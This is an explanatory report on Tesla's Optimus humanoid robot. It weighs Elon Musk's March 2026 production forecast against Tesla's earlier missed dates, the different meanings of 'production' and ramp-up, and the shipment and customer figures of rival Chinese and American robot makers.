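# Tesla's Optimus 3 robot: Musk's March 2026 production forecast and what followed

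## What Optimus is and what counts as production

Optimus is a humanoid robot with two legs, two arms and roughly the build of an adult. The American carmaker Tesla announced it in 2021 and has been developing it since. Tesla intends it first for factory work. Rogelberg (2025, *As EV sales continue to plummet, Elon Musk says Optimus robots will*) says it is meant for jobs that people find menial and often dangerous. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has promised much more over the years, including help around the house.

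In March 2026 Musk said that Tesla was in the final stages of completing the third generation of the robot, Optimus 3 (also called V3 or Gen 3). He expected production to start very slowly that summer and to reach high volume around the summer of 2027. How well that forecast has held up depends partly on what "production" means, because Tesla, Musk and the press have used the word for several quite different things.

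### The machine

In 2021, Tesla planned a robot 173 cm tall and weighing 57 kg. The current one seems to be heavier. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, Musk spoke of a "70-kilogram robot" (Tesla, 2026). He mentioned the figure in passing while discussing breakdowns, so it is not a specification. Weight matters in a breakdown because Optimus has no wheels, so when it fails it falls over and somebody has to carry it away.

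Every powered joint in such a robot needs an actuator, which is a motor with gearing that turns its fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Engineers describe how a joint or hand can move by counting its degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. An elbow that only bends has one, and a shoulder that swings forwards, swings sideways and rotates has three. The human hand has about 27 in a very small space, so robot hands are hard to build.

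A generalized task is one that a robot does when asked or shown how, without having been programmed for it. Musk said in July that a person could ask Optimus to do something or play it a video. A robot can also follow a scripted routine or copy a human operator's movements by remote control, and all three can look the same on film. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots mixed with guests largely under remote control. On Tesla's July call, Musk said that no humanoid robot could yet do generalized tasks, which would include Optimus, and that Optimus would be the first to do them.

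### The generations

Tesla showed two prototypes on one evening in September 2022. The first was a rough development robot that walked using what the presenter called "semi-off-the-shelf actuators", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected*. The second had actuators, a battery pack and a control system that Tesla designed itself, but it could not yet walk. The article cautioned readers against crediting the second robot with what the first had done.

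Gen 2 followed in December 2023. It was slimmer, and its hands had 11 degrees of freedom. Tesla presented a hand with 22 degrees of freedom in November 2024. There is little documentation of version 2.5. Humanoid.Guide's *OPTIMUS V2.5*, a third-party database entry whose figures should be treated with some caution, lists a weight of 55 kg and hands with 22 degrees of freedom.

Tesla's January 2026 earnings report, quoted in techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026), described Optimus 3 as "meant for mass production", with major upgrades over version 2.5, including a new hand. That hand may not be the one in Tesla's patents, which has 22 degrees of freedom and 25 actuators, although many descriptions of Optimus 3 use those numbers. Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed* (2026), a vendor's blog post, carries an April update in which Musk says that the patented design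 did not work and that Optimus 3 will not use it. The table therefore gives no count for the Optimus 3 hand.

Optimus 4 is still only planned. Tesla would build it in Texas and make more of the parts in-house. Musk said on the April 2026 earnings call that he expected the Texas factory to start production around the summer of 2027, according to the Equibles transcript.

| Version | When | What changed |
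|---|---|---|
| First prototypes | September 2022 | One walking robot with largely bought-in actuators; one with Tesla's own actuators that could not yet walk |
| Gen 2 | December 2023 | Slimmer body; hands with 11 degrees of freedom |
| Gen 2.5 | By January 2026 | Hands with 22 degrees of freedom, according to a third-party database |
| Optimus 3 | 2026 | First version that Tesla designed for mass production; another new hand |
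| Optimus 4 | Planned, from about summer 2027 | More parts made in-house; ten times the intended annual volume of Optimus 3 |

### What "production" can mean

A new robot usually begins as a prototype that engineers build by hand from parts they have bought or machined one at a time, adjusting any that do not fit. Next comes a small-batch trial build of some dozens or hundreds of units, to test whether ordinary workers can assemble the robot from ordinary parts by following instructions. The company then installs a permanent line, which produces its first units slowly. Volume output means that the line runs at roughly the rate it was built for. Delivery to outside customers is separate from these stages and need not come last, since a firm can sell robots from a trial build, or make thousands for its own factories and sell none.

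A company can truthfully say that a robot is "in production" at very different volumes, whether or not anyone outside the company has received one. For example, the maker of an invented robot called Porter could say so in March, when it assembles 40 units for testing at benches in a rented hall. It could say so again in November, when the first unit leaves a new permanent line that makes 15 a week, and again eighteen months later, when the line makes 2,000 a week. An investor who read only the three announcements could not tell whether the company was making 40 robots in total or about 100,000 a year.

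Tesla itself uses "production" about this loosely. Humanoid.Guide writes that human workers at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, "produced" version 2.5, and classes the same robot as a prototype. Tesla's Semi truck is a better example. On 22 July 2026 Musk told analysts, "We have started production with the Tesla Semi truck." Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published earlier that afternoon, described the Semi as still on track to enter production later in the year at a new factory in Nevada. Both statements can be true if Musk meant early trucks and the update referred to the new factory's line, but a listener could not have known that.

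The updates give each product a status. The second-quarter update uses "Design development", "Construction" (which covers both the building and the installation of tools), "Commissioning", "Early Ramp" and "Production", and Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) also has "Pilot Production". Both list Optimus under "Construction". The labels are only partly helpful, because none of them shows whether a customer has received anything, and "Production" covers a very wide range. The Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, had only begun production in the second quarter but had the same label as the Model Y, which Tesla builds by the hundred thousand.

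By October 2026 Optimus had moved to "Early Ramp", according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). This status corresponds to the first units from a permanent line. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reported that production had started but that customer shipments had not, and might begin in 2027. Musk expected those shipments around the end of 2027, so even on the company's own forecast, customers would be able to buy the robot about fourteen months after it entered production.

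It also matters who made a given statement. Tesla's quarterly updates, filed with the US securities regulator, describe what the company says it has done. Weekly build figures for Optimus have come from journalists citing unnamed people. Musk's dates are forecasts, and Tesla opens its earnings calls by warning that results could differ materially from its executives' predictions.

### Design capacity, output and the ramp

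Design capacity is the number of units a finished line should be able to make in a year. Output is the number it actually makes in a given week or year. Tesla notes the difference under its capacity table: "Installed capacity ≠ current production rate".

Production can stay far below installed capacity for years. Tesla's update for the third quarter of 2025 listed an installed capacity of 100,000 cars a year for the Model S and Model X line at Fremont, whose space the Optimus line has since taken over. That quarter, Tesla built 11,624 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y. Even if all of them had been Model S or X, the line would have run at under half its capacity, and some were Cybertrucks. The Cybertruck line has a capacity of more than 125,000 a year. Tesla built 8,822 vehicles in the same category in the second quarter of 2026, so Cybertruck output was at most about 28% of capacity.

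The Fremont line is designed to make 1 million robots a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports the weekly figure from Musk's October call as about 20,000 (dividing by 52 gives 19,231). A factory running without stopping would have to finish a robot every 32 seconds. All of Tesla's car factories built 451,758 vehicles in the second quarter of 2026, or about 34,750 a week. An output of 500 robots a week would be 26,000 a year, or 2.6% of the design capacity. Tesla has not published its actual Optimus output. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that the October report gave no output, orders or sales revenue for Optimus and left the robot's capacity entry blank.

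The ramp is the period in which output climbs from the first units towards design capacity. Plotted against time it tends to trace an S-curve: nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again as the line approaches its limit. A common way to write such a curve is

r(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where r is weekly output, K the design capacity per week, t₀ the moment at which output reaches half of K, and k the steepness. While output is far below K it grows almost exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/k. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a line with a capacity of 20,000 a week makes 300 a week today and that output at this early stage doubles every two months. It then needs about twelve months to reach 10,000 a week, and eight or nine more to reach 19,000. If the early doubling takes three months instead of two, the halfway point moves from twelve months away to eighteen. A few weeks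 of early output figures would hardly allow an outsider to tell the two cases apart, and this is one reason why forecasts made at the bottom of an S-curve deserve wide error bars. Real ramps are lumpier than the formula, since a single missing component can stop the line.

Musk has said repeatedly that the flat part will be long for Optimus. In April he put this down to a "totally new supply chain, totally new technology". In July he said that when Tesla started making electric cars, it could get wheels, mirrors, windshields and body panels from existing suppliers. No such suppliers existed for Optimus, so Tesla has had to build a supply chain or make the parts itself. He expected the robot to be harder to scale than any product Tesla had made before.

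According to Dolphin Research's notes on the October 2025 earnings call, Musk argued that the pace of the production ramp would depend on the most troublesome component. 易 reports the same argument a year later, with a count of about 10,000 parts. If suppliers can deliver enough of 9,999 parts for 5,000 robots a week, but enough of the last one, say a small gear in a finger, for only 300, then the line makes 300 robots a week, and speeding up the other parts doesn't help. The parts list can also change. In October the design was still changing in places, and production of a redesigned part has to start again from low numbers.

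### Built, but not at work

For ordinary cars, output is a fair proxy for usefulness because the buyer supplies the driver. A humanoid robot can do only what its software allows unless someone operates it remotely, so even one with two good arms is of little use if it can't understand the job. Hardware faults can also limit what it does. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) describes both problems in September, when Tesla was making several hundred robots a week: their hands broke, and their AI could not apply what it had learned to new tasks. In October, Musk still listed making a robot that doesn't wear out after a month of use among the unsolved problems.

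Tesla wrote in its second-quarter update that the first Optimus robots would go to the Optimus Academy, its plan to have thousands of robots practise tasks to produce training data. The data may well be worth the expense. But a robot in the Academy counts towards output just as one on a factory floor does, even though it can spend all day practising without making or moving anything a customer will pay for.

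## 2021 to January 2026: earlier dates for Optimus and what came of them

Musk had given dates for Optimus on at least nine occasions before March 2026. He gave dates for showing a prototype on stage, starting production, building a certain number of robots in a year, having robots do useful jobs in Tesla's factories, and selling them to other companies. Tesla met some of these dates and missed others by a year or more, so it matters which of these milestones a new forecast is for.

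### 2021 to 2024: a prototype, then a series of guesses

Musk announced the robot on 19 August 2021, at the end of a livestreamed Tesla event about AI. Tesla had no robot to show. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk claims Tesla will debut a humanoid robot next year* (2021) described a model that stood still and a person in a costume who danced. "Obviously, that was not real," Musk said afterwards, and promised a prototype in 2022. The newspaper suggested the robot might be vaporware, a product that is announced but never delivered. It had some reason to, since Musk had promised a million driverless taxis by the end of 2020 and Tesla had yet to deploy one.

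In June 2022 Musk postponed that year's A.I. Day by six weeks, according to Hetzner (2022) in *Elon Musk delays Tesla's A.I. Day to finish work on the Optimus*. Tesla still showed its two prototypes that September, within the year Musk had named.

By then Musk had also given a date for production, saying at an event in Austin in April 2022 that Tesla had "a shot at being in production for version 1" in 2023. Electrek (2022), a news site that covers electric vehicles, called this surprisingly aggressive even for Musk. Tesla had not yet shown the public a robot that could walk. It presented Gen 2 in December 2023 but was still not producing robots in any quantity.

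On the April 2024 earnings call, an investor asked whether any robots were doing factory work and when mass production would start. Musk first said the robots could do simple factory tasks, then corrected himself to "factory tasks in the lab" (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call*, 2024). He expected to have Optimus "in limited production in the factory" and "doing useful tasks" before the end of 2024, and thought Tesla might be able to sell it to others by the end of 2025, but he called these forecasts "just guesses".

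"Limited production in the factory" could mean that a factory was making robots or that robots were helping to make cars. The mention of useful tasks suggests the second meaning, which is how journalists read it, but they were less careful to preserve Musk's hedge. Morris (2024), in *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*, wrote that Musk "had boasted" of robots working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year.

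Morris was writing because Musk had just postponed his dates. On 22 July 2024, Musk posted that Tesla would have "genuinely useful humanoid robots in low production for Tesla internal use" in 2025 and, "hopefully, high production for other companies in 2026". Both dates were about a year later than those he had given on the April call. Morris also recalled a video from earlier that year in which Optimus seemed to fold laundry, but a person almost out of the frame was controlling its movements.

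Tesla built only a few dozen robots in 2024, according to the American technology news site The Information, cited in *Optimus Bot* (2025) by the German site heise online.

### The 2025 output target

Musk first forecast a specific number of robots on Tesla's January 2025 earnings call. *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025) reprints the transcript. Musk said Tesla's internal plan called for roughly 10,000 robots that year. He said Tesla would "probably not" succeed in building exactly that many by the end of December, but when it came to several thousand, he said, "Yes, I think we will." He was confident that those robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year.

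Later accounts often give 10,000 as Musk's prediction, which is a little unfair. He described 10,000 as the plan and predicted several thousand.

The plan was hard to reconcile with what Musk said about the factory on the same call. Tesla was still designing the production line, which would make roughly 1,000 robots a month at its full rate. To build 10,000 robots in the remaining eleven months, Tesla would have needed to average about 909 a month, or 91% of the line's capacity, starting immediately. Even 3,000 robots would have meant about 273 a month from February onwards. The robot's design was not settled either. Musk compared the project to redesigning a train as it goes down the tracks, while also redesigning the tracks and the stations.

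The longer-range forecasts depended on this first step. Musk hoped to multiply output by ten every year, or perhaps only by five, and said that at such rates it would not take many years to reach 100 million robots a year. Six years of fivefold growth would raise annual output to about 78 million from a base of 5,000 robots, but to under 8 million from a base of 500. Musk's "very rough guess" was that deliveries to other companies would start in the second half of 2026, with a second production version of the robot.

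In March 2025 Musk repeated the target to Tesla's staff, this time as at least 5,000 robots. Fortune (2025) reported from the meeting that Tesla had scheduled ten "legions" of Optimus for production. A Roman legion had roughly 5,000 soldiers, so ten would match the 50,000 robots Tesla aimed to build in 2026, according to *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025).

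Tesla has published no total for 2025, and everything known about the shortfall comes from the press. DIGITIMES (2025), a Taiwanese trade publication with sources among suppliers, reported that by the end of May Tesla had secured parts for 1,200 robots and completed close to 1,000. Tesla had then paused production and put off buying more parts until it had revised the hardware, which was likely to take about two months. In July, a person with knowledge of the program told The Information that Tesla had built hundreds of robots so far. The two figures are roughly compatible, but the sources may have defined a finished robot differently, because some Optimus robots were sitting unused at a Tesla site, mostly complete but without hands or lower forearms.

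In October The Information reported that Tesla had given up the target. According to Sun's account of that report, employees had repeatedly told Musk that 5,000 was too ambitious, and Tesla cut the goal to 2,000. Over the summer, staff told Musk that they could build 2,000 robots but that the robots would not be very useful because of technical problems with the hands. Tesla then dropped the plan to build thousands and went back to improving the hands and other parts of the design.

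If this account is right, Tesla could apparently have built a respectable 2,000 robots in 2025 but chose not to, because it had little use for robots with poor hands. That was probably sensible, and it means a faster assembly line would not have enabled Tesla to meet its forecast.

Optimus also had problems beyond its hands. DIGITIMES listed overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak battery endurance. According to heise online, Milan Kovac, who had led the robot's engineering, left in June, and some employees privately doubted whether complex humanoids made sense for factory work at all. The robots already in Tesla's factories were sorting batteries and carrying out inspections. Musk himself has confirmed the main cause, saying that Tesla was "struggling" to perfect the hands, as The Information reported in a headline.

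### October 2025: a new set of dates

On 22 October 2025 Musk replaced the abandoned target with a schedule for Optimus 3. According to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he said Tesla would have a "production intent prototype" ready to show in the first quarter of 2026, "probably February or March". Tesla would also build a line to make a million robots a year, with production "hopefully" starting towards the end of 2026. Musk did not say how many robots Tesla would build in 2026.

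Musk was also franker than before about the engineering, saying that the forearm and hand were electromechanically more difficult than the rest of the robot combined. Most of the actuators that move the fingers sit in the forearm, as most of the muscles do in a person, so the two have to be designed together. He called Optimus 2 "almost impossible to manufacture". When an analyst asked how production could start in 2026 with so much work left on the hand, Musk answered that engineers would keep changing parts after production began, because they often discover very late which ones are hard to make.

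On that call, Musk said that a robot program needs scale to matter, because "it's not relevant if it's just a few hundred robots". According to press accounts, Tesla built a few hundred to about a thousand in 2025.

Musk kept to 2026 at the shareholder meeting in November, announcing that Optimus would go into production that year, according to Molla's *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting*.

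### The position in January 2026

On 20 January 2026 Musk lowered expectations for early production of Optimus and the Cybercab. He was replying to an investor who had posted that the Cybercab was fewer than 100 days from production. Musk said that because almost everything in the two products was new, production would be "agonizingly slow" at first but would "eventually end up being insanely fast" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). He gave no dates for either phase.

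Tesla published its quarterly update eight days later and held its earnings call the same afternoon. In the update, Tesla promised to unveil Optimus 3 in the first quarter. Press summaries differ slightly on the production goal. Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026) reported a goal of mass production by the end of the year, while SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that Tesla was aiming to start production before the end of 2026 and projected mass-market sales for 2027. SiliconANGLE's version is easier for Tesla to meet and agrees with what Musk had said in October.

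On the 28 January call, Musk said that Tesla would "probably unveil Optimus 3 in a few months", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). That could easily run past the end of March, the deadline Tesla had set in writing only hours earlier. Musk also announced that the million-a-year line would go into the Model S and Model X space at Fremont, and again predicted that production would increase slowly, in a "stretched out S-curve".

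An investor then asked how many robots were working in Tesla's factories, what they did and how they had affected output. Musk gave no number. He said Optimus was "still in the R&D phase" and had done "some basic tasks in the factory", but was "not in usage in our factories in a material way". He said Tesla retired old versions as it built new ones, and that the robots were there mainly to learn. He did not expect "significant Optimus production volume until probably the end of this year".

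Many people know an overstated version of this answer. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that Musk admitted in January that "zero" robots were doing "useful work" in Tesla's factories. Neither expression is Musk's. The transcript does not contain "useful work", and the robots were doing some basic tasks, partly for training. Electrek's paraphrase is still fair on the main point. A year earlier, Musk had been confident that several thousand robots would be doing useful things by the end of 2025, and he now said Tesla was making no material use of any.

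In *Tesla Earnings*, the investment research firm Morningstar wrote that the plan to begin mass manufacturing Optimus in 2026 came as a surprise because its analyst had thought the project was still several years away.

In March, Musk forecast that production would start that summer, several months sooner than Tesla's most recent dates of "towards the end" of 2026 and "before the end" of 2026. Earlier changes had pushed the date back. The shift is smaller when measured by production volume, because a very slow start in the summer could lead to the significant volume that Musk had told investors to expect around the end of the year.

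### What the earlier dates say about a new one

The table includes outcomes up to autumn 2026 for forecasts that were due that late. The delays shown for deliveries to outside customers are based on Musk's latest forecast, which is around the end of 2027, and will grow if that date is pushed back.

| Forecast | Due | Result | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021: a prototype | 2022 | Tesla showed two in September 2022 | None |
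| April 2022: version 1 in production | 2023 | Trial builds in 2025; a permanent line running by October 2026 | Nearly three years to the permanent line |
| April 2024: robots doing useful tasks in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Basic tasks, but no material use by January 2026 | Over a year, and still open in January 2026 |
| April 2024: sales outside Tesla | End of 2025 | None by October 2026 | About two years |
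| July 2024: low production of "genuinely useful" robots for Tesla | 2025 | Hundreds built, according to press reports; no material use | Low production on time, usefulness late |
| July 2024: high production for other companies | 2026 | No customer shipments by October 2026 | At least a year |
| January 2025: several thousand robots; March 2025: at least 5,000 | End of 2025 | Tesla dropped the target in the summer, according to press reports | Missed; no published total shows when Tesla caught up |
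| January 2025: deliveries to other companies | Second half of 2026 | None by October 2026 | Twelve to eighteen months |
| October 2025 and January 2026: Optimus 3 unveiled | First quarter of 2026 | In April Musk moved it to about the middle of the year | At least a quarter |
| October 2025 and January 2026: Optimus 3 line starts | Towards the end of 2026 | Production under way by October 2026 | None |

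Tesla met its forecasts for showing a prototype and, at the second attempt, for starting a production line, but these were modest goals. It did much worse on its dates for useful robots, thousands of robots and outside customers. On this record alone, the summer start was fairly believable in March 2026, but high volume a year later was much more doubtful.

The expected wait for customer deliveries has also changed little, shortening by roughly six months over two and a half years. In April 2024 Musk forecast outside sales in about 20 months. The forecast wait was 17 to 23 months in January 2025 and about 14 months in October 2026.

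In Tesla's favor, it has often been late and then built products in very large numbers. Musk wanted to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Tesla got there only in the summer of 2018. Yet Tesla produced 1.85 million vehicles in 2023, so the missed deadline was a poor guide to what the company would go on to build. On the January 2025 call, Musk complained that the media report when he is late and never when he is early, and he cited the Shanghai factory as a project finished early. By April 2026, Tesla listed that factory's installed capacity as more than 950,000 cars a year.

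Other Tesla products fit the argument less well. Marquardt (2022) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla will begin selling its Cybertruck in 2023* that Musk had promised the truck for the following year three years in a row. Tesla started making it in late 2023 and reached 1,000 a week the next spring, but more than two years later the production line was still running far below capacity. Driverless taxis did worse. Musk had promised a million by the end of 2020, but in January 2026 he counted "well over 500" Tesla vehicles carrying paying passengers, and some of those still had a person in the driver's seat.

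Manufacturing problems were the main cause of the Model 3's delays, and buyers already had a use for the car once Tesla could build it. Software delayed Tesla's self-driving taxis. Musk says that by far the three hardest problems in making a humanoid robot are building a good hand, developing AI that works in the physical world, and producing the robot at scale. Tesla's history with cars is evidence that it can solve the production problem, but much weaker evidence that it can build the hand. The taxis are the closest precedent for the AI.

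This record can't be used to calculate how far to adjust a new date. It contains only about ten forecasts, all made by Musk about Optimus, and they are not independent tests because most replaced an earlier forecast that had failed. Several have no clear threshold because Musk never said how many robots count as "high production" or what a robot must do to be "genuinely useful". Tesla also designed Optimus 3 for mass production after concluding that the previous generation was nearly impossible to make, so the failure to mass-produce the old design is weak evidence of how fast a factory could make the new one.

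## March 2026: Musk's statement and the rival robots it dismissed

Musk gave the new dates on 11 March 2026 (Long, 2026, *Musk's latest interview*), in an interview at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis hosted the interview, which went out live on X, Musk's social network. Diamandis released the recording as a podcast six days later, and *Elon Musk* (Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, 2026) has a full transcript. A little over two of the interview's 24 minutes are about Optimus.

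Diamandis asked when Optimus 3 would be ready, when he could buy "one or two", and whether Tesla would sell or lease it. "We're in the final stages of completion of Optimus 3," Musk replied. He said it would be "by far the most advanced robot in the world" and that "nothing's even close". He had not seen a demonstration of any robot as good, he said, but he conceded that "maybe they're out there or they're secret or something".

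Musk said he thought Tesla would "start production on Optimus three this summer, but very slow at first", with output following a classic S-curve. Tesla would "probably reach high volume production around summer next year". He said the design of Optimus 4 would be complete in 2027, and that Tesla would try to release an improved design every year.

Musk's strongest description of the state of the design was "final stages of completion". He did not call the robot "essentially complete", give a number of robots for 2026 or 2027, or answer the question about buying or leasing one.

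Some coverage made Musk sound more certain than he was. Teslarati's *Elon Musk shares big Tesla Optimus 3 production update* quotes the passage on rival robots but stops just before he concedes that better ones might exist in secret. BASENOR's *Tesla Optimus V3 Production Starts This Summer* (2026), a parts retailer's blog post, says "Musk didn't hedge", although in the transcript he says "I think", "probably" and "maybe" within about a minute. Alongside Musk's dates, the post also gives an annual capacity of 10 million robots and a price of $20,000 to $30,000, neither of which comes from the interview.

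### What would make each claim true

Musk's claim that the design was nearly finished has no deadline. He may have meant a design freeze, the point at which engineers stop changing parts so that suppliers can make the tools to produce them. In that case, replacing a major part such as the hand later would prove him wrong. But he had told investors in October 2025 that engineers would keep changing parts after production began, so he probably meant something looser, perhaps a prototype that was almost good enough to show. On 31 March, the last day of the quarter in which Tesla had promised to unveil Optimus 3, Musk posted, according to Teslarati, that the robot could move around but needed some finishing touches before Tesla presented it.

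The start of production is easier to check, because summer ends around 22 September. But "production" could mean a trial build of a few dozen robots or the first Optimus 3 off the permanent line at Fremont. Musk had also said the start would be very slow, so any output above zero would fit his forecast.

"High volume" is the most important phrase in the statement and also the least precise. The threshold could be 1,000 robots a week, or 52,000 a year. That is about as many humanoids as the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) expects the whole world to ship in 2026, but only 5% of the Fremont line's design capacity. The threshold could also be 10,000 a week, which is half the design capacity, where an S-curve is steepest.

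The choice greatly affects how fast Tesla has to grow. Suppose the line makes 10 robots a week in July 2026. To reach 1,000 a week a year later, output has to double about every eight weeks, and to reach 10,000, about every five. If Tesla made 1,000 a week in the summer of 2027, Musk could reasonably say it was making humanoid robots in high volume, though a skeptic could point out that 95% of the line's capacity was unused.

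The podcast's transcript quotes Musk as promising "design clean" for Optimus 4 in 2027, evidently a mishearing of "design complete", the wording that Teslarati prints. Tesla has until the end of 2027 to finish the design, but outsiders will have to rely on the company's word or wait to see the robot. That deadline also fits poorly with the plan to start building Optimus 4 in Texas around the summer of 2027, which would require a finished design well before the end of the year.

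Musk said Tesla would "try" to release a new design every year, which is more an intention than a forecast. Tesla has been slower than that so far. Gen 2 came fifteen months after the first prototypes, and Optimus 3 was still unfinished more than two years after Gen 2. Yearly redesigns could also slow the growth in output, though Tesla could limit this by giving each version its own production line, with Optimus 3 staying at Fremont while Texas builds Optimus 4.

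People could have tested only the last claim, that no other robot was close, on the day. The answer depends on whether "advanced" refers to the number of robots a company makes, the work they do for customers, or how capable they are. A company can lead in one of these without leading in the others.

### Robots built and shipped

Tesla was well behind in the number of robots shipped when Musk spoke. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. According to the breakdown in Robotics and Automation News (2026), the Shanghai start-up AgiBot had 39% of shipments, Unitree of Hangzhou had 32%, and UBTech of Shenzhen had 7%. The American start-up Figure had 2%. Tesla had 1%, or about 130 robots, as did Agility Robotics, the American maker of the Digit robot.

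Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) ranks Tesla much higher, in fifth place with nearly 5% of 16,000, or just under 800 robots. The figures may differ because Omdia counted shipments, and Tesla was not shipping Optimus to anyone, while Counterpoint counted installations. Counterpoint attributed Tesla's share to its growing production of Gen 2 and Gen 2.5. The higher figure fits better with press reports that Tesla built a few hundred to about a thousand robots that year. AgiBot had about six times as many robots as Tesla by Counterpoint's count and about forty times as many by Omdia's.

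All such figures are rough. The research firm IDC put the 2025 total at about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year. Omdia's estimate of a 32% share works out to about 4,200, but Fortune (2026) cites an Omdia figure of over 5,000. Estimates for the first half of 2026 also conflict. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares two worldwide totals, 19,100 and 22,000, with a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

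The Chinese lead over Tesla was much smaller in full-size humanoids, the kind Tesla makes, than in the headline numbers. AgiBot's range also includes half-size and wheeled robots, and IDC classed only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 robots AgiBot shipped in 2025 as full-size. That is ten times Tesla's total on Omdia's figure and less than twice on the higher estimate.

During 2026 the Chinese companies grew quickly. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) cites Counterpoint's estimate of over 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. The table converts market shares into approximate numbers of robots.

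| Maker | 2025, Omdia | 2025, Counterpoint Research | January to September 2026, Counterpoint Research and Infox.ru |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,100 | 5,100 | 14,300 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | 4,300 | 11,200 |
| UBTech | 900 | Just over 800 | 4,100 |
| Figure | 260 | Not in the top five | Not in the top five |
| Agility | 130 | Not in the top five | Not in the top five |
| Tesla | 130 | Just under 800 | Not in the top five |

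AgiBot's 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026 average about 370 a week. By September, press reports put Tesla's output at several hundred a week, so Tesla may have matched the market leader's weekly rate within six months of the interview. However, AgiBot was shipping its robots while Tesla was keeping its own. AgiBot also had a long head start, having made 20,000 humanoids in all by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

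The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship about 60,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2026 and half a million in 2030, according to GDN Online. At its design capacity, Tesla's Fremont line alone would make twice the 2030 figure. But forecasts of this market have sometimes been too low. In June, Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell around 28,000 humanoids in 2026. The five largest makers, all Chinese, had shipped more than that by the end of September, if Counterpoint's count is right.

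### Paying customers and useful work

Of the 22,000 robots shipped by all makers in the first half of 2026, about 4,000 were for manufacturing, warehouses and logistics, the kind of work Tesla has in mind for Optimus. According to Counterpoint Research, manufacturing took 13% of shipments, and warehouses and logistics took 5%. More than 60% were for entertainment and performance or for research and producing training data, and about 19% were for services such as guiding visitors and working in shops.

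Some of those 4,000 have industrial customers. AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, in partnership with the manufacturers Longcheer and Joyson. UBTech is perhaps the closest Chinese counterpart to Tesla, since it sells mainly to carmakers and electronics manufacturers. It has raised its 2026 target for its industrial robot, the Walker S, from 2,000–3,000 units to 5,000. UBTech's sales jumped to about 3,200 robots in the third quarter, but Infox.ru links the increase to a new series for interacting with visitors, so many of these probably did not go to factories.

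Other robots are sold for uses further from factory work. Unitree's main humanoid is the G1, a small robot that sells mostly to researchers and educators. AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Galbot, a smaller Chinese company, has robots in pharmacies that it runs with the delivery company Meituan, and that project has moved from a trial to regular operation. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) names shops, theme parks and public places as the main sources of growth.

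People are paying for these machines. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in the first half of the year. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.817 billion yuan in the first nine months, although it also sells four-legged robots. Tesla had no revenue of this kind from Optimus. But revenue from theme parks that rent robots to entertain visitors is weak evidence that robots are ready for a factory that needs a part fitted every minute.

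Counterpoint analyst Ethan Qi said that humanoids were entering factories, warehouses and logistics mostly as experimental projects. The firm expects wider use there in the first half of 2027. In January it forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of new installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics made up 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, so the mix would have to change very quickly to meet that forecast.

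The American companies had fewer robots and were at an earlier stage. IDC found that Figure, Agility and Apptronik were still largely running pilot tests in 2025 and had shipped only tens of units, according to IT Brief UK. For Figure, that is far below the roughly 260 units implied by Omdia's estimate of the company's share. IDC listed Tesla's robot as still in internal testing.

Boston Dynamics, owned by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, is introducing its humanoid robot, Atlas, gradually. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that Hyundai had opened a center in Georgia to train and test the robot. Pilot operations began there in June 2026. Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 Atlas robots in its own and Kia's factories over the next few years, and to build an American factory that can make 30,000 a year.

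The first of these robots will not start work until 2028, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). They will begin with parts sequencing, putting components in the order the assembly line needs them. Hyundai wants Atlas to assemble parts by 2030. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Atlas went to a semiconductor factory for the first time, for real-world testing.

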